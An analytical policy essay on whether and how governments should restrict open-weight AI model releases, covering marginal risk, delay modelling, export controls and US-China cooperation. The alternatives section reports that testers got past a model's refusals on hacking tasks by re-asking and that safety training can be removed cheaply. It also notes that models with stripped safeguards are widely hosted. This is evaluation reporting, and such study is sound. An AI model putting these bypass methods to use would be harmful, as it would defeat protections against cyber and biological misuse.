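The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a release's marginal risk as the risk it adds to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The idea shaped the debate in 2024, when Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued for judging an open model against its substitutes. NTIA also considered marginal risk that year before advising against restrictions.

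To measure marginal risk, a reviewer picks a specific threat, such as break-ins at hospitals, and asks what an attacker could already do with public models and other tools. The reviewer then tests how much more an attacker could do with the new model once its safeguards are removed. The result depends heavily on which existing models are used for comparison. On a test of attacks on software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, scored 24%, according to TechInformed. K3 therefore added 8 points over GLM-5.2 but nothing over the best closed models. GLM-5.2 is the fairer comparison for an ordinary criminal, because the closed models have stronger safeguards.

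A cheap model can also add risk without being the most capable, because attackers can make more attempts for the same money. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. With $850, an attacker could make ten attempts with Opus or about 714 with DeepSeek's model, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far into the network.

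In biology, the best-known example is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. OpenAI found that the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than what people already had, and released it in August 2025.

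Özcan and colleagues object that such a decision relies on a moving target, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that each of seven releases raises the chance of a successful attack by 10%. None of them looks alarming, but together they nearly double the chance:

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

A reviewer could prevent this by also setting a fixed limit on total risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It argues that these models need their own margin of safety, because developers lose most of their ways to prevent misuse once the weights are public.

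### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose a government blocks the release of the best open-weight model, and three other developers would release equally capable open models 4, 7 and 12 months later. Blocking only the best model delays public access to its abilities by 4 months. Also blocking the first of the other three extends the delay to 7 months, and blocking the second extends it to 12.

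Theft shortens the delay. Assume a 10% chance at the end of each month that someone steals the weights and publishes them. The first month is safe, the second is safe with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.9², and so on. The average delay over n months is therefore

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

| Developers restricted | Delay without theft | Average delay with theft |
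|---|---|---|
| The leader | 4 months | 3.4 months |
| The leader and the next developer | 7 months | 5.2 months |
| The leader and the next two | 12 months | 7.2 months |

Theft shortens the shortest delay by only about two weeks but the longest by nearly five months. A government that plans a long restriction therefore has to protect the weights much better than one that wants a delay of a few months. The table's figures apply only if the thief publishes the weights. A foreign intelligence service would more likely keep them to itself, which would end the lead over that country without helping criminals.

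With distillation, the first match could come after perhaps 3 months instead of 4, because rivals can start copying as soon as the developer sells hosted access. The developer can slow them down by watching for suspicious accounts or limiting who gets access. Copying may also work less well for some dangerous abilities. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking might be evidence of this.

### What defenders could do with the time

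AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. But a repair protects nobody until people install it. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI, verifies them and passes them to the organisations that need to act. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws.

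Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a chosen group of defenders puts protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the weights become public:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the defenders' rate of deployment per year, λ the adversary's rate of finding a substitute, and τ the length of the delay in years. In Commey's baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average, and λ is 0.95, so the adversary needs about a year. The defenders then have a 50% chance of succeeding within 4 months, 63% within 7 months and 70% within 12 months.

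If the adversary needs only three months on average (λ = 4), however, the defenders' chance is 34% in 4 months and only 38% in 12. Tripling the length of the restriction barely helps, because the adversary has usually found another model by then. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the 4-month figure from 34% to 53%. A government that withholds a model should therefore probably put much of its effort into repairing software faster. Commey recommends tying the release to milestones such as tested patches, which seems better than picking a date in advance.

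A delay of a few months may accomplish less against biological threats, because developing and stockpiling vaccines takes much longer than fixing a browser. Some protections are quicker, such as the stricter screening of DNA orders that Özcan and colleagues propose, but a government would have to use the delay to introduce them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told NTIA that narrowly targeted export controls might help with open models that could substantially assist someone in starting a pandemic. The possible harm is so large that even a modest delay could be very valuable, but there is less reason to expect that a model will be safe to release afterwards.

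### Could restrictions make things worse?

In the paper *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting releases without providing a supervised alternative pushes people to use AI without oversight. Some would use unauthorised tools, and others would turn to providers outside Western rules. Countries that can't train their own models would also depend more on foreign cloud companies. Gomes adds that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through fine-tuning services, though the provider can still close their accounts.

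As evidence of displacement, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither example closely resembles a ban on publication. Employees can break a rule against using a public chatbot because it is still available to them, but nobody can secretly download weights that were never published or leaked. The argument is stronger against bans on models already released, such as the proposed American bans on Chinese models.

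Restrictions would also reduce outside scrutiny. AISI says some of its research on model transparency requires access to weights. Defenders sometimes need weights too, as Hugging Face did after the July attack, when hosted models refused to help. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have their own vetted model ready. A government that restricted releases could still give weights privately to incident responders, but this would help large organisations more than the thousands of small ones that officials would overlook.

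A country that acts alone in restricting its models may also lose influence without slowing anyone down. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, French President Emmanuel Macron said at the G7 summit in June 2026 that an American power to shut off models overnight would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies relying on them. Lawfare calls the American chip controls a cautionary tale because China's lag shrank during three years of tightening restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that Chinese laboratories adapted by making their methods more efficient, although the controls limited their computing power.

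China might have caught up faster with more chips, so the shrinking gap doesn't show that the chip controls failed. Withholding weights may also do less to spur new methods than withholding chips, which gives a laboratory a new reason to invent methods that need fewer of them. A laboratory that can't download a rival's model was probably trying to match it anyway.

The main reply to all these objections is that a government can end a mistaken delay, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once it has been released. *Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay on the blog dri.es, calls this the strongest argument for restricting a release. The essay still recommends blocking one only on extraordinary evidence, when safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. That seems a sensible standard for a long ban, but it is too demanding for a delay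 of a few weeks, because officials may need that time to find out whether the evidence exists. The risk is that officials will keep extending the delay, since the argument about irreversibility doesn't weaken with time.

### What the alternatives can and can't stop

Several other measures could reduce the dangers while leaving most releases alone.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
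|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Publication of a model whose dangers show up in tests, if someone acts on the results | Abilities that testers miss or users add later |
| Staged release | Attacks on flaws that defenders repair in time | Misuse once the weights are public |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Misuse by people who can't restore it | Retraining by skilled groups |
| Controls on chips and computing | Some training of new models, and large-scale use of very big ones | Use of small models on ordinary machines |

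Testing can be quick. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, though it was rough. TechInformed reports that the testers ran only some of their evaluations because of how they had to host the model, and that their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers currently have little incentive to disclose how they manage risks, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what to check.

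In July 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale copying. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls the company's concerns about hacking credible but warns that restricting access could favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers. Testing is the easiest of Anthropic's proposals to defend because a harmless open model can pass the tests.

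A staged release gives defenders time to prepare before the full model is public. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it in 2019. Moonshot waited only 11 days with Kimi K3. That is enough time for a few tests but not for a hospital to repair its network, so staged releases help defenders only if the stages last much longer.

Safeguards that developers build into open weights are still easy to undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed a large model's safety training for less than $200 of computing, or with about a hundred examples. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

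Commey argues that removable safeguards can still be useful because they deter casual users, and assumes in the baseline that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. This seems optimistic, because casual users don't need to know how to remove safeguards if they can download a model without them. Özcan and colleagues found thousands of models on Hugging Face with the safeguards already removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

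Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data should last longer than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the ability back has to supply the missing material. But The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* warns that people can fine-tune open weights on specialised data to make them much more capable in the fields that cause concern. Özcan and colleagues add that methods for erasing knowledge after training may weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined user. Removing hacking knowledge would also hurt defenders, who use it too. Removal makes more sense for a few narrow topics in biology that hardly any ordinary user needs.

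### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if they are applied only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that people can't easily avoid and that few suppliers control. Unpublished weights qualify because one company holds them, but they stop qualifying once they are published, because anyone with a copy can supply more. Advanced chips also qualify, because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

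Rented computing is a weaker chokepoint. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%. American rules can therefore affect many foreign users, but they have little effect on a Chinese laboratory that trains on its own machines and publishes the resulting model.

Chip controls mainly help to keep a lead, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. They do less to stop criminals, who only need to run a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 advanced chips for Kimi K3, which puts the full model out of reach for most small groups, but a smaller model may be good enough for an attack. Running costs also fall quickly. According to figures that Gomes quotes, using a model as good as the original ChatGPT became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. A model that only companies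 can afford to run today may be within a criminal's budget in a year or two.

### Could the United States and China agree on limits?

In the delay example, suppose the leader and the developer 4 months behind it are both Chinese, the developer 7 months behind is American, and the one 12 months behind is in a third country. China could achieve a 7-month delay by restricting releases alone. China and the United States could achieve a 12-month delay together, so American cooperation would add 5 months.

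As of early December 2026, neither Beijing nor Washington appears to have publicly proposed matching limits on open weights. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* described how, in July, Beijing was considering how widely Chinese models should be available abroad, while Washington was considering how widely to allow them in the United States. Each was acting for its own reasons and asked for nothing in return. Both countries' official policies support open models, and China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities.

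Private experts have suggested something narrower. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both countries have an interest in cooperating on open models that could help people make biological weapons. This is more promising than a general limit on frontier models because a pandemic would harm both countries, while a general limit would also affect which country leads, and each government wants its own to lead.

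A limit on publication would be much easier to verify than a limit on training. If a company posts forbidden weights, everyone can see them, and if it offers hosted access first, foreign experts can test the model before the weights are released. But a foreign government would discover a violation only when it was too late to prevent the damage. The violating government could also blame a deliberate release on thieves, or secretly pass the weights to a friendly country.

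Limits on training would require inspectors to know what happens inside data centres. Gomes discusses proposals to add tamper-resistant components to AI chips. These could confirm, for example, that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing how the developer trained it. The components would mostly have to go into new chips, so existing chips would stay outside the system for years. Gomes also wants to tie the most capable models to approved machines so that nobody can copy them without permission. Gomes argues against restricting access, but this rule would end ordinary open-weight releases of frontier models.

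Verification may be a smaller obstacle than the uneven effect on American and Chinese companies. The best American models are already closed, so a ban on publishing frontier weights would change little for the companies that make them, while Moonshot and Z.ai would have to give up the strategy that won them users around the world. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously looser chip controls. Washington would then give up part of its lead to reduce misuse. Both sides would give up far less under an agreement that covered only models with a tested ability to help start a pandemic, because few developers have a commercial reason to include that ability in the models they publish.
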